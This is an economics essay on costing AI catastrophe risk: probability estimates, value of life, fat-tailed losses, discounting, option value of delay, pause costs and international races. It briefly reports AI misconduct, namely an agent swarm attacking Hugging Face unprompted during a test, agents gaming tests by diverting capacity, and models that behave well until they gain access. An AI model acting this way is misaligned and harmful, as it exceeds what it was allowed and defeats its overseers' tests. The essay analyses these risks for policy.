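In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley put a price on actual measures. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

Shulman and Thornley take their estimate of the danger from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. An American alive today therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

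The package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect it to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then choose cautious inputs at each step:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe is a cut of at least 0.055 points in each American's risk of death.
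2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At a VSL of $7 million, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% brings it to $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test, and would do so even if we counted only the benefits to Americans already alive. They would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, a benefit worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Using that estimate, a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

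Discount rates and life values account for only part of that range, and both come from official guidance. The assumed risk reductions of 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points have no such source. To defend the lower figure, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the present world and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but 0.1 points is a twentieth of the whole risk they estimate for the decade, and 0.5 points is more than a quarter of it. In Jones's model, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points. Shulman and Thornley's lower figure is more than 20 times that, and their higher figure is more than 100 times that.

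Only about $10 billion of the package goes to AI. Most of the money goes to biological threats, where the evidence is much better. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. There is no similar evidence for the AI spending. On the same cautious inputs, it would need to lower the risk of global catastrophe by about one in 65,000 to justify its cost, and whether a $10 billion research programme would do that is a matter of judgement.

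### Disasters that leave survivors

An AI disaster might kill thousands or millions of people without ending humanity. The fewer people it would kill, the more a rule has to lower its chance, in proportion, to justify the rule's cost. If the disaster would kill 1% of Americans, a $50 billion rule has to lower its chance by one in 680, compared with one in 68,000 if it would kill all of them.

A rule would have to do far more to justify its cost if the accidents it prevented were purely economic. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers at airlines, companies and public services. RAND cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and roughly $13 billion worldwide. A $50 billion rule with no other benefits would have to prevent about ten such accidents in the United States to pay for itself.

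RAND's July 2026 paper describes four futures, from occasional small incidents to a world in which AI does near-catastrophic damage that greatly exceeds its benefits. It also considers backup systems, emergency plans and looser links between computer networks, which the calculations so far have left out. These measures limit how far an accident spreads but don't make one less likely, so in the formula (p₀ − p₁) × L, they lower L, the size of the loss.

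When costs and benefits are close, a small reduction in damage can decide whether a country gains from AI. If AI brings benefits of 100 and damage of 102, a country loses 2. If it keeps the damage 5% lower, it gains about 3. The paper also uses a 5% advantage, as a notional example rather than an estimate. Resilience is useful in more futures than a rule aimed only at extinction, because it also helps with accidents the size of the CrowdStrike outage, but it doesn't help in a disaster that nobody survives.

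### Can the expected loss be infinite?

All these calculations multiply a probability by a finite loss. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed that for some risks the product has no finite value, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't handle them. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Valuing a lower chance of an AI catastrophe involves the tail of a probability distribution, where the worst outcomes lie. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls very quickly in a thin tail and slowly in a fat one. With η = 2 and no allowance for the value of being alive, well-being is −1/c, where c is consumption. A disaster that halves consumption for a year then lowers well-being by as much as a year's consumption is worth today, with every dollar counted at its current value. A disaster that halves consumption ten times over lowers well-being by 1,023 times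 that amount.

Suppose a single halving has a 1% chance. With the thin tail, each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before. With the fat tail, the chance of n halvings is 1% divided by n³.

| Number of halvings | Loss, in years of today's consumption | Chance × loss, thin tail | Chance × loss, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.00004 | 0.01 |
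| 20 | About 1 million | Almost 0 | 1.3 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | Almost 0 | About 400 |

The thin-tail column, including all the rows in between, adds up to 0.027, or 2.7% of a year's consumption. The fat-tail column has no finite total, because the losses grow faster than the probabilities shrink. The same happens for any η above 1, although the growth starts further down the table if η is close to 1. At η = 1, each halving adds the same loss, and the fat-tail total is about 1.1% of a year's consumption.

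Weitzman argued that an analyst's uncertainty about a distribution produces fat tails. Even if nature follows a thin-tailed distribution, an analyst with few observations doesn't know how wide it is and has to allow for the possibility that it is very wide. Averaging over the possible widths fattens the tail. The argument seems to apply at least as well to advanced AI, for which there are no relevant observations.

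William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a fat enough tail and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Such a utility function implies that society would give up almost everything to avoid an extremely small chance of zero consumption. Neither people nor governments behave that way. Governments, for example, spend modest amounts on tracking asteroids.

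Robert Pindyck objected to the utility function too. If there is a limit to how much an extra dollar can be worth to someone very poor, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail. He also showed that a thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

The example above gives both results if it includes a value for being alive. In the model from earlier sections, a year of life is worth six years' consumption and death counts as zero, so nobody can lose more than 6 in a year. With that limit, the expected loss is 0.018 under the fat tail and 0.0225 under the thin one. The thin tail is now worse because it makes moderately bad disasters more likely, and the limit stops the extreme ones from dominating the expected loss.

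The method therefore works if the possible loss has a finite limit, but the analyst has to choose that limit. Weitzman replied to his critics that the result can then depend heavily on a number nobody knows. In the official arithmetic, the limit is the $3.4 quadrillion. An infinite expected loss wouldn't have helped anyone choose a rule anyway, because if some chance of the worst outcomes remains with or without the rule, the expected loss is infinite in both cases and the difference between them is undefined.

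### Do people not yet born count?

The $3.4 quadrillion figure covers only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and some philosophers think this is by far the worst thing about it. How much this loss adds to the figure depends on two separate questions, both of which are disputed.

One disagreement is over whether it is a loss if someone never exists. A person can care fully about the people who will live in 2100, and want to leave them a clean and safe world, without believing that anyone is wronged if those people are never born. On that view, extinction is terrible for the living, but the calculation includes no further loss for people who never exist. Others hold that a good life adds value to the world whenever it occurs, so the absence of billions of future lives would be an enormous loss.

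The other disagreement is over discounting. Future people will be richer, which is a reason to discount their dollars but not their lives, so the only reason left to discount their lives is pure time preference. In the debate over climate policy, Nicholas Stern set this rate at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and William Nordhaus set it at 1.5%.

About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. If births continue at that rate and each life is valued at $10 million, the discount rate determines how much future lives count in the analysis.

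| Yearly discount on future lives | Future lives counted, millions | Smallest worthwhile cut for a $50 billion rule |
|---|---|---|
| They don't count | 0 | 1 in 68,000 |
| 7% | 51 | 1 in 78,000 |
| 3% | 120 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 1.5% | 240 | 1 in 116,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,600 | 1 in 788,000 |

At ordinary discount rates, counting future generations adds 15% to 71% to the benefit, which is less than the uncertainty about the value of a statistical life (VSL). Future generations account for most of the benefit only when the rate is close to zero. At exactly zero, the total is again infinite unless humanity ends at some date.

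Shulman and Thornley advise people who do care about the distant future to leave this argument out of government policy. At 0.1%, the table's figures would justify giving up a year's GDP to lower the risk by one in 1,300. Governments could pay researchers high salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never come out, and they would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. No democratic government could sustain such a policy. Shulman and Thornley think voters would accept spending based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. If voters are willing to pay something extra for the distant future, the government should spend that too, for example on refuges.

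Their claim that the acceptable policy achieves almost as much is convincing only if the cheap measures provide most of the possible reduction in risk. If lowering the risk from AI took something as costly as a long worldwide pause, a calculation that ignores future people might reject it while one that includes them would not. For a $50 billion rule, analysts can mostly set aside the dispute over counting future people, because the threshold for justifying the rule is already low without them.

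### How likely is a catastrophe?

Published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from 0% to nearly 100%. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at 0%, while Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano say about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky almost 100%. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of around 10% to 25%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

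These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Ord's 10% covers a century and includes disasters that people survive but civilisation never recovers from. Jones's 1% is the chance of death over about a decade. Shulman and Thornley use an earlier survey question about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, to which the median answer was 5%. Multiplying any of these figures by the VSL of the whole population assumes that everyone dies, so using a figure that includes survivable outcomes overstates the benefit.

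The answers themselves may be unreliable. In one survey, slightly rewording the question changed researchers' predictions implausibly. In February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of near or total human extinction by 2100 at 9%, with AI responsible for about 8 percentage points of that. But these forecasters may understate the risk, since they can safely bet on survival when nobody will be left to collect points if they are wrong. People who chose to work on AI because they were already worried about it may instead overstate the risk.

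The sceptical case rests on how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argues that causing human extinction wouldn't be easy, and considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns. This is a good reason to assign extinction a lower probability, but a weaker reason to dismiss smaller disasters.

The next table shows what share of the risk a rule would have to remove to be worth its cost. It treats all of these estimates as if they referred to the death of every American.

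| Who holds a view like this | Chance of catastrophe | Share a $50 billion rule must remove | Share a $1 trillion rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 0% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| A sceptic (invented) | 0.01% | 15% | Never worth it |
| Jones's basic case | 1% | 0.15% | 2.9% |
| Median researcher, earlier survey | 5% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Ord | 10% | 0.015% | 0.3% |
| Hinton, Christiano | 50% | 0.003% | 0.06% |

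Whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 50% matters little for a $50 billion rule. Even at 5%, the rule has to remove only 0.03% of the risk to justify its cost, and a rule that does anything useful probably removes more than that. Whether the chance is 1% or something like 0.01% can change the verdict, because at 0.01% the rule would have to remove a seventh of the risk. An agency unsure whom to believe would use an average, which the higher estimates affect most. Someone who gives LeCun a 90% chance of being right and Ord a 10% chance gets an average of 1%, the same as Jones's estimate.

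*Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that insurers, governments and AI companies will need estimates of catastrophic losses whether or not regulation is strict. Insurers have to set premiums, and governments that may have to pay for the damage need to know how large it could be. People with money at stake may therefore produce better estimates, though this is more likely for accidents that an insurer could survive than for extinction.

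### How much does a rule lower the chance?

There is even less evidence about how much rules would reduce the risk than about the risk itself. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy about 11 categories of legal and policy measures, in three rounds in early 2025. The experts had limited optimism about the measures. This is the judgement of a small panel, and it doesn't include an estimate of how many percentage points any measure would take off the chance of a catastrophe.

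An expert could reasonably vote for a rule that they think will probably fail, because the rule can still pass a cost-benefit test. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a $50 billion rule with a one-in-a-hundred chance of working passes as long as it would remove about 3% of the risk if it worked.

The calculation is much less forgiving if the rule could make things worse. Audits might give false reassurance, or a strict American rule might move development to countries with weaker safeguards. Take a $50 billion rule that either lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points or raises it by the same amount. Each outcome is worth $3.4 trillion, one as a gain and the other as a loss. If q is the probability that the rule helps, its expected benefit is

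$3.4 trillion × (2q − 1),

and this exceeds $50 billion when q is above 50.7%. At 49%, the rule does $68 billion of expected harm before anyone has paid for it. Doubling the rule's cost to $100 billion raises the required q only to 51.5%.

With a loss as large as $3.4 quadrillion, the compliance costs that agencies know best have almost no effect on the result. The result depends instead on whether the agency thinks the rule is slightly more or slightly less likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. The agency would therefore learn more from studying how a rule might backfire than from refining its estimate of compliance costs. It could also change the rule to make backfiring less likely, for instance by exempting safety research or waiting for other countries to agree to the same limits.

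## What does delaying frontier AI cost, and when is it worth it?

The main drawback of slowing frontier AI is the delay itself, which is also the main benefit because it gives more time for safety work. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. At the end of November, he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. On current estimates, this wait would gain only a few months.

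Two developments over the summer had persuaded him. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

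The November proposal, as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, rules out only uses of a new model that "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". The developer could still sell the model and use it for safety research, so customers would lose nothing at first, but subsequent models would reach them later.

### A 60-day wait, in practice

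Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait before every new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about one. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gets similar results. His median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

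Both calculations use the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI speeds up AI research, so they are not independent, and Lifland says his figures are highly uncertain. If they are about right, the earlier upper bound of one-third fewer generations greatly overstated the cost. A single five-month delay lowers consumption by about 0.4% if AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, and by about 3% if it adds eight. The benefit is also smaller, because five months is much shorter than a year or two.

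Anthropic's own measures are smaller still. Besides running its 14-day trial, the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, this helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In Lifland's model, the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The number of fixed issues doesn't measure risk, but Anthropic seems to have done some security work while slowing its progress very little. Some of the benefit people expect from a delay may come from moving staff and computers to safety rather than from the delay itself.

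### The people who die in the meantime

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will bring such cures, people will die in each month of delay who would otherwise have been cured, and an analyst can compare those deaths directly with the deaths a delay might prevent.

About 3.1 million Americans die each year, or some 760,000 every 90 days. If AI-designed medicine would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying every cure by 90 days would lead to about 76,000 more deaths, a loss of $1.1 trillion at the official value of a statistical life. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans by one in 4,500. If AI-designed medicine would prevent every death, the required reduction would be one in 450.

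These numbers are probably too demanding. Most of the people who die in a given 90 days are old, while extinction would also kill children, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would make a delay easier to justify. New drugs also have to go through trials, which take years however capable frontier models are. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* predicts that current capabilities would support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, once there are enough data centres. That is a columnist's judgement with no estimate behind it, but the cost of a pause is limited, because it postpones only the benefits that require new models.

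The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from lost lives furthest, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people alive now and supposes that superintelligence could give them very long lives. A stripped-down version shows how the timing works. Let m be the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, and p the chance that AI kills everyone if developers launch it today. When life after a successful launch would be very long, waiting another year is worth it roughly if

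fall in p over the year > m × (1 − p).

The left side counts the people whom waiting a year saves from a catastrophe, and the right side counts those who die during that year and would have survived the launch. In the United States m is about 0.9%, so with p at 20%, a year's wait has to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, these people should wait seven years, until p is about 4%. If it removes only 3% of the remaining risk each year, they should launch at once and accept the 20% risk.

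Bostrom concludes that, under many of the assumptions he tries, developers should build the system quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This result depends on leaving out everyone not yet born. An analyst who counted future generations would favor a longer wait, because they would lose almost nothing if AI came a few years late but would never exist if it killed their ancestors.

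### A two-period example of option value

Delaying frontier AI can give people time to learn more before they decide, as well as time for safety work. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision can't be undone and people will know more later, keeping the choice open has a value, called option value, that an ordinary comparison of average outcomes leaves out. Their examples concerned nature, such as whether to develop wild land, but the same arithmetic applies to AI.

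Suppose deploying an AI model this year would earn society $10 billion. After that, the model would earn another $100 billion if it turned out to be safe (a 90% chance) and cost $800 billion if it turned out to be dangerous (a 10% chance). Nobody could recall it once it was deployed.

| Choice, $ billion | This year | Later, if safe | Later, if dangerous | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | 100 | −800 | 20 |
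| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy next year whatever happens | 0 | 100 | −800 | 10 |
| Wait, learn, and deploy only if safe | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Deploy a tenth now and the rest only if safe | 1 | 100 | −80 | 83 |

An analyst who compares deploying now with never deploying will recommend deployment, because deploying now is worth $20 billion and never deploying is worth nothing. Delaying deployment by a year loses $10 billion of that value, leaving $10 billion, if no one learns whether the model is dangerous. If someone does find out during the year, waiting is worth $90 billion. The option value is the difference between waiting with that information and waiting without it, or $80 billion.

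Waiting can be worthwhile even if the research is imperfect. If the year's research would identify a dangerous model with probability q, and never mistakenly identifies a safe one as dangerous, waiting is worth $(10 + 80q) billion. This is more than deploying now is worth when q is above one in eight. If q is zero, waiting loses $10 billion compared with deploying now.

The case for waiting depends mostly on deployment being irreversible. If developers could recall the model before it did harm, deploying now and withdrawing it when necessary would be worth $100 billion, and nobody should wait.

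### Can it be the regulation that is irreversible?

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research organisation, uses option value to reach the opposite recommendation. In comments to the White House science office, it argues that governments should apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence about AI, because waiting keeps open the option of writing a better rule. A rule written too early may ban useful things and miss harmful ones, and it can persist long after it is obsolete.

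A permanent ban is the second row of the table. It is worth nothing, which is worse than deploying the risky model today, so option value supports a pause only if the pause can end.

ICLE's main precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, under which Congress barred safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious accident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. An industry with reusable rockets has developed since then, and the aviation regulator now has flight data to base its rules on.

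But Congress put off only the rules protecting people who had chosen to board a rocket. The regulator could still license launches and enforce safety standards for the general public. Most of the people exposed to a frontier AI system have not chosen that risk, so the law's protection of bystanders may be the better precedent. Society can also recover from a rocket crash and learn from it. Waiting for evidence is sensible for AI harms of that size, such as biased hiring software or small outages, but much less so for a harm that might leave no chance to write a better rule.

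ICLE also recommends that AI regulations expire on a set date and go through periodic review. This is good advice, but it weakens the case against acting early, because a rule that lapses after two years is fairly easy to undo. However, Congress can't recover whatever the country lost in those two years, including any delayed cures and any lead lost to a rival.

### Do people learn by waiting or by using AI?

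Whether a pause produces information depends on where the information comes from. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that earlier economic models of AI regulation allowed for only one source at a time.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed in 2024 that society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes. The best policy is then to adopt it slowly at first and faster as the dangers fail to appear. If possible damage grows in proportion to the gains, a technology that raises growth more should spread more slowly, whereas a normal cost-benefit analysis might suggest the opposite. Joshua Gans assumed in 2025 that regulators instead discover harms by watching people use AI. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, so learning generally favours it, and the case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

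In the two-period example, someone who agrees with Gans that only use is informative should expect $10 billion from waiting and $20 billion from deploying. Deploying a tenth of the system, shown in the last row of the table, is worth $83 billion. It gives up most of this year's income but reveals the danger while the damage is a tenth as large. Staged testing has the same logic. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in 2023 that compulsory testing isn't enough by itself, because developers who don't pay for the harm will release systems that are too risky. When tests are cheap, combining them with liability for harm comes close to the best outcome. These approaches work only if a small trial shows what a full release would do, and it may not if a model behaves well until it has enough copies or enough access to do damage.

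Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo of MIT model both kinds of learning together. In their model, a technology is either good or bad, and a company decides in each period how far to scale it up, but can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society is, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. They find that no policy gives the regulator a better worst-case outcome than an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's growth in each period that changes as evidence comes in.

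The proof assumes that the company is always keener than society to proceed, so the regulator needn't worry that it will go too slowly. If the company stays below the limit, it must be waiting in case bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too. The regulator can therefore set the limit using only what it knows, and the company can use its private knowledge only to go slower than the limit allows. The result would fail for a company more cautious than society, such as one that feared lawsuits out of proportion to the harm it might do.

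Amodei's waiting period resembles such a limit, since an agency could lengthen it as evidence arrived. But the theorem doesn't justify starting at 60 days rather than 20 or 600. The right starting length depends on how dangerous the regulator thinks AI is and how quickly people are learning about the danger.

### What a month of safety research achieves

Safety research differs from information because it can make a dangerous system less dangerous. How much a delay is worth then depends on how much protection each month of research provides, and nobody has measured that. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around this one unknown. (Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, not to be confused with Joshua Gans.)

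He divides the danger into two parts. Some of it comes with every month that an AI of a given ability is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger one. Slowing down does nothing about the danger per step, and it adds months of the other kind. A pause in which nobody works on safety can therefore raise the total risk. With safety work, the pause is worth having if

share of later danger that a month's research removes × danger still to come > danger during the month.

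Here "danger" means cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1 for the rest of development would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe. In that case, if a month with today's models adds 0.01, a month's pause reduces total danger only if the research done during it removes more than 1% of the later danger. If the rest of development adds only 0.02, the research has to remove more than half of it.

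Gan then asks when a government can promise both that the risk will never exceed about 1% a month and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. Without regulation, development in his scenario takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company uses all its computers for safety research, and the research is as productive as Gan initially assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months. The promised schedule allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. The government can't keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the safety work alone would take more than 34 months.

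A near-optimal plan is to put all computing power into safety research first and then repeat the original development path. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and keep the rest on safety research. If research is just productive enough for the plan to fulfil both promises, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If research is as productive as Gan first assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers starts with only 7.5 months of safety research, and they lose 4.1%.

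The 75% figure, like much of the rest, is a worked example from the AI Futures Project, so these figures describe one scenario. But they show that the same promise can be easy, hard or impossible to keep, depending on a number that a regulator would have to guess.

Some of the safety gain may not require a delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from research that makes models stronger. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had during the 18 months, and most of the extra safety work comes early, the risk falls from 75% to 51% and every new capability still arrives on time. Allowing a slowdown as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point for the same loss of services. Slowing research becomes more attractive when customers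 have already given up a lot, or when they couldn't use the computers freed by finishing safety work early. A government that wants more safety could therefore start by requiring a larger share of computing power for safety research, and use delay only to address the risk that remains.

The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. Research done now protects every later model, which favours an early pause, but later research may be more productive because the models will be closer to the dangerous ones and can do some of the work. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an open AI safety problem on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days managed 23%. If that holds for harder problems, a month's pause in 2027 would produce more safety research than one in 2026. But in Gan's model, a late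 pause can't undo risks people have already faced.

### Lost profits overstate the loss to society

An agency estimating the cost of a delay will probably look at what AI companies would lose. Those losses can be a poor guide, even setting aside who the shareholders are, because a company's return on AI capacity differs from society's. Pinter (2026) explains why in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*.

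Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents use some of it for useful work but divert the rest to things their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more they divert, the more likely an accident that destroys part of everyone's output.

The plainest gap between private and social gains arises because each company ignores its own effect on the chance of such an accident. Imagine a data centre that earns its owners $100 million a year but raises the yearly chance of losing a tenth of US output by one in 100,000. The average loss, spread over the whole country, is $30 million a year, so society gains only $70 million. A higher chance of an accident also makes useful work less rewarding to the agents, who then divert more. The remaining gap comes through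 wages. When all companies expand together, they bid up wages, which lowers the profit from useful work and again leads the agents to divert more. In Pinter's single-industry economy, all these effects work in the same direction, and a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off.

With two industries, the conclusion can reverse. In his example, one industry makes software and the other makes consumer devices. More AI in the device industry produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and expensive. The higher relative price draws agents in the software industry back to useful work, so total diversion falls. The market had therefore invested too little in AI for devices. The same charge on AI capacity raises welfare if applied to one industry and lowers it if applied to the other. The price effect that draws agents back to useful work disappears when the two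 industries' products can easily replace each other.

Pinter asked several AI systems for plausible values of the model's parameters, and their central estimates imply little diversion and little extra risk for now. He acknowledges that this is weak evidence. The theory gives a reason to subtract something from lost profits when estimating the cost of a delay, but no reliable figure for how much. In some industries, it may give a reason to add to lost profits instead.

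### What other countries do meanwhile

The calculations so far assume that everyone observes the delay. If only the United States slows down, a dangerous capability arrives on the delayed American date or the foreign date, whichever is earlier.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones by date of public release. If China kept advancing at the same pace, an American pause of any length could delay dangerous AI by about seven months at most. But Chinese companies are this close partly because they train on the outputs of American models, buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates, largely from America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power, that they would otherwise be 13 or 14 months behind. An American pause would therefore slow Chinese companies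 somewhat too. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up with a frontier that had stopped advancing.

On that estimate, a three-year American pause delays the first dangerous system by about a year, while Americans go without their own new models for three. The second and third years add to what Americans lose without delaying that system any further. A 60-to-90-day wait causes a total delay of up to five months, which is shorter than the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, and that merely holding back the release of finished models might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

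Evidence on copying is scarce, and the amount of copying may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that others extract from its models by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, which would give the United States more room to wait. But Chinese progress would also depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay would slow China less.

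Lifland thinks making AI safe will require many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States might have over China, so he wants an agreement with China. He would pause immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this objection applies to a pause by one side, and that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want one that included everybody. Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply to a pause by everybody.

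### The race on paper

Rivalry also changes how much safety each country chooses. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled this in 2016 as a race in which each team can move faster by neglecting precautions. A disaster can become more likely if there are more teams, if they are more hostile to each other, or if they know more about each other's progress. These results depend mainly on the assumption that whoever finishes first gets most of the prize. Later models vary the set-up, for example by letting developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance.

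A small example shows how this affects a national cost-benefit analysis. Two countries share a prize of 100. If both go at the same pace, each gets 50. If one is faster, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of a disaster is 5% when both go slowly, 10% when one goes fast and 15% when both do. In a disaster, each country loses 400.

| Average result for our country | The other goes slowly | The other goes fast |
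|---|---|---|
| We go slowly | 30 | −30 |
| We go fast | 50 | −10 |

An analyst who takes the other country's choice as given will recommend speed, whatever that choice is. If both governments follow that advice, each ends up at −10 when it could have had 30. The arithmetic is correct, but the analysis treats the other country's choice as fixed when a treaty could change it.

The trap also depends on the size of the disaster. Going fast gains a country 40 and adds five percentage points of risk, so if each country would lose more than 800 in a disaster, both would choose to go slowly without a treaty. Governments that really believed AI could kill everyone would have much less reason to race than the usual comparison with an arms race suggests. Those that race presumably think the danger is small or expect to control it.

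In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) makes another argument against racing. He argues that countries that give up safety rules to get ahead don't become more secure, because they soon lose the lead but the danger remains. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Weaker rules everywhere also make it easier for anyone to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. ChinaTalk's account of copying supports his claim that the lead doesn't last, since some of what the United States gains by going faster soon helps China go faster too.

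He is less convincing when he says that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites finds that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. That finding has little bearing on a rule whose whole purpose is delay. Giving up a lead also isn't necessarily harmless just because the lead is short-lived. If the most dangerous period lasts only a few months, who is ahead during those months could matter a great deal.

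Companies face the same problem among themselves. OpenAI, which stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, says the pause hurt its competitive position and wants common standards so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that Anthropic has written that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to take part.

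No government can currently verify compliance with such an agreement. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do so. Their letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, mentions an "option to buy time" but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Developing the tools would create the option to delay later, and it is cheap because it delays nothing now. In the two-period example, being able to wait and learn is worth $70 billion more than deploying at once, so a government that saw a one-in-ten chance of using the tools should be willing to pay up to $7 billion for them.

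## Which other decision rules could replace or limit cost-benefit analysis?

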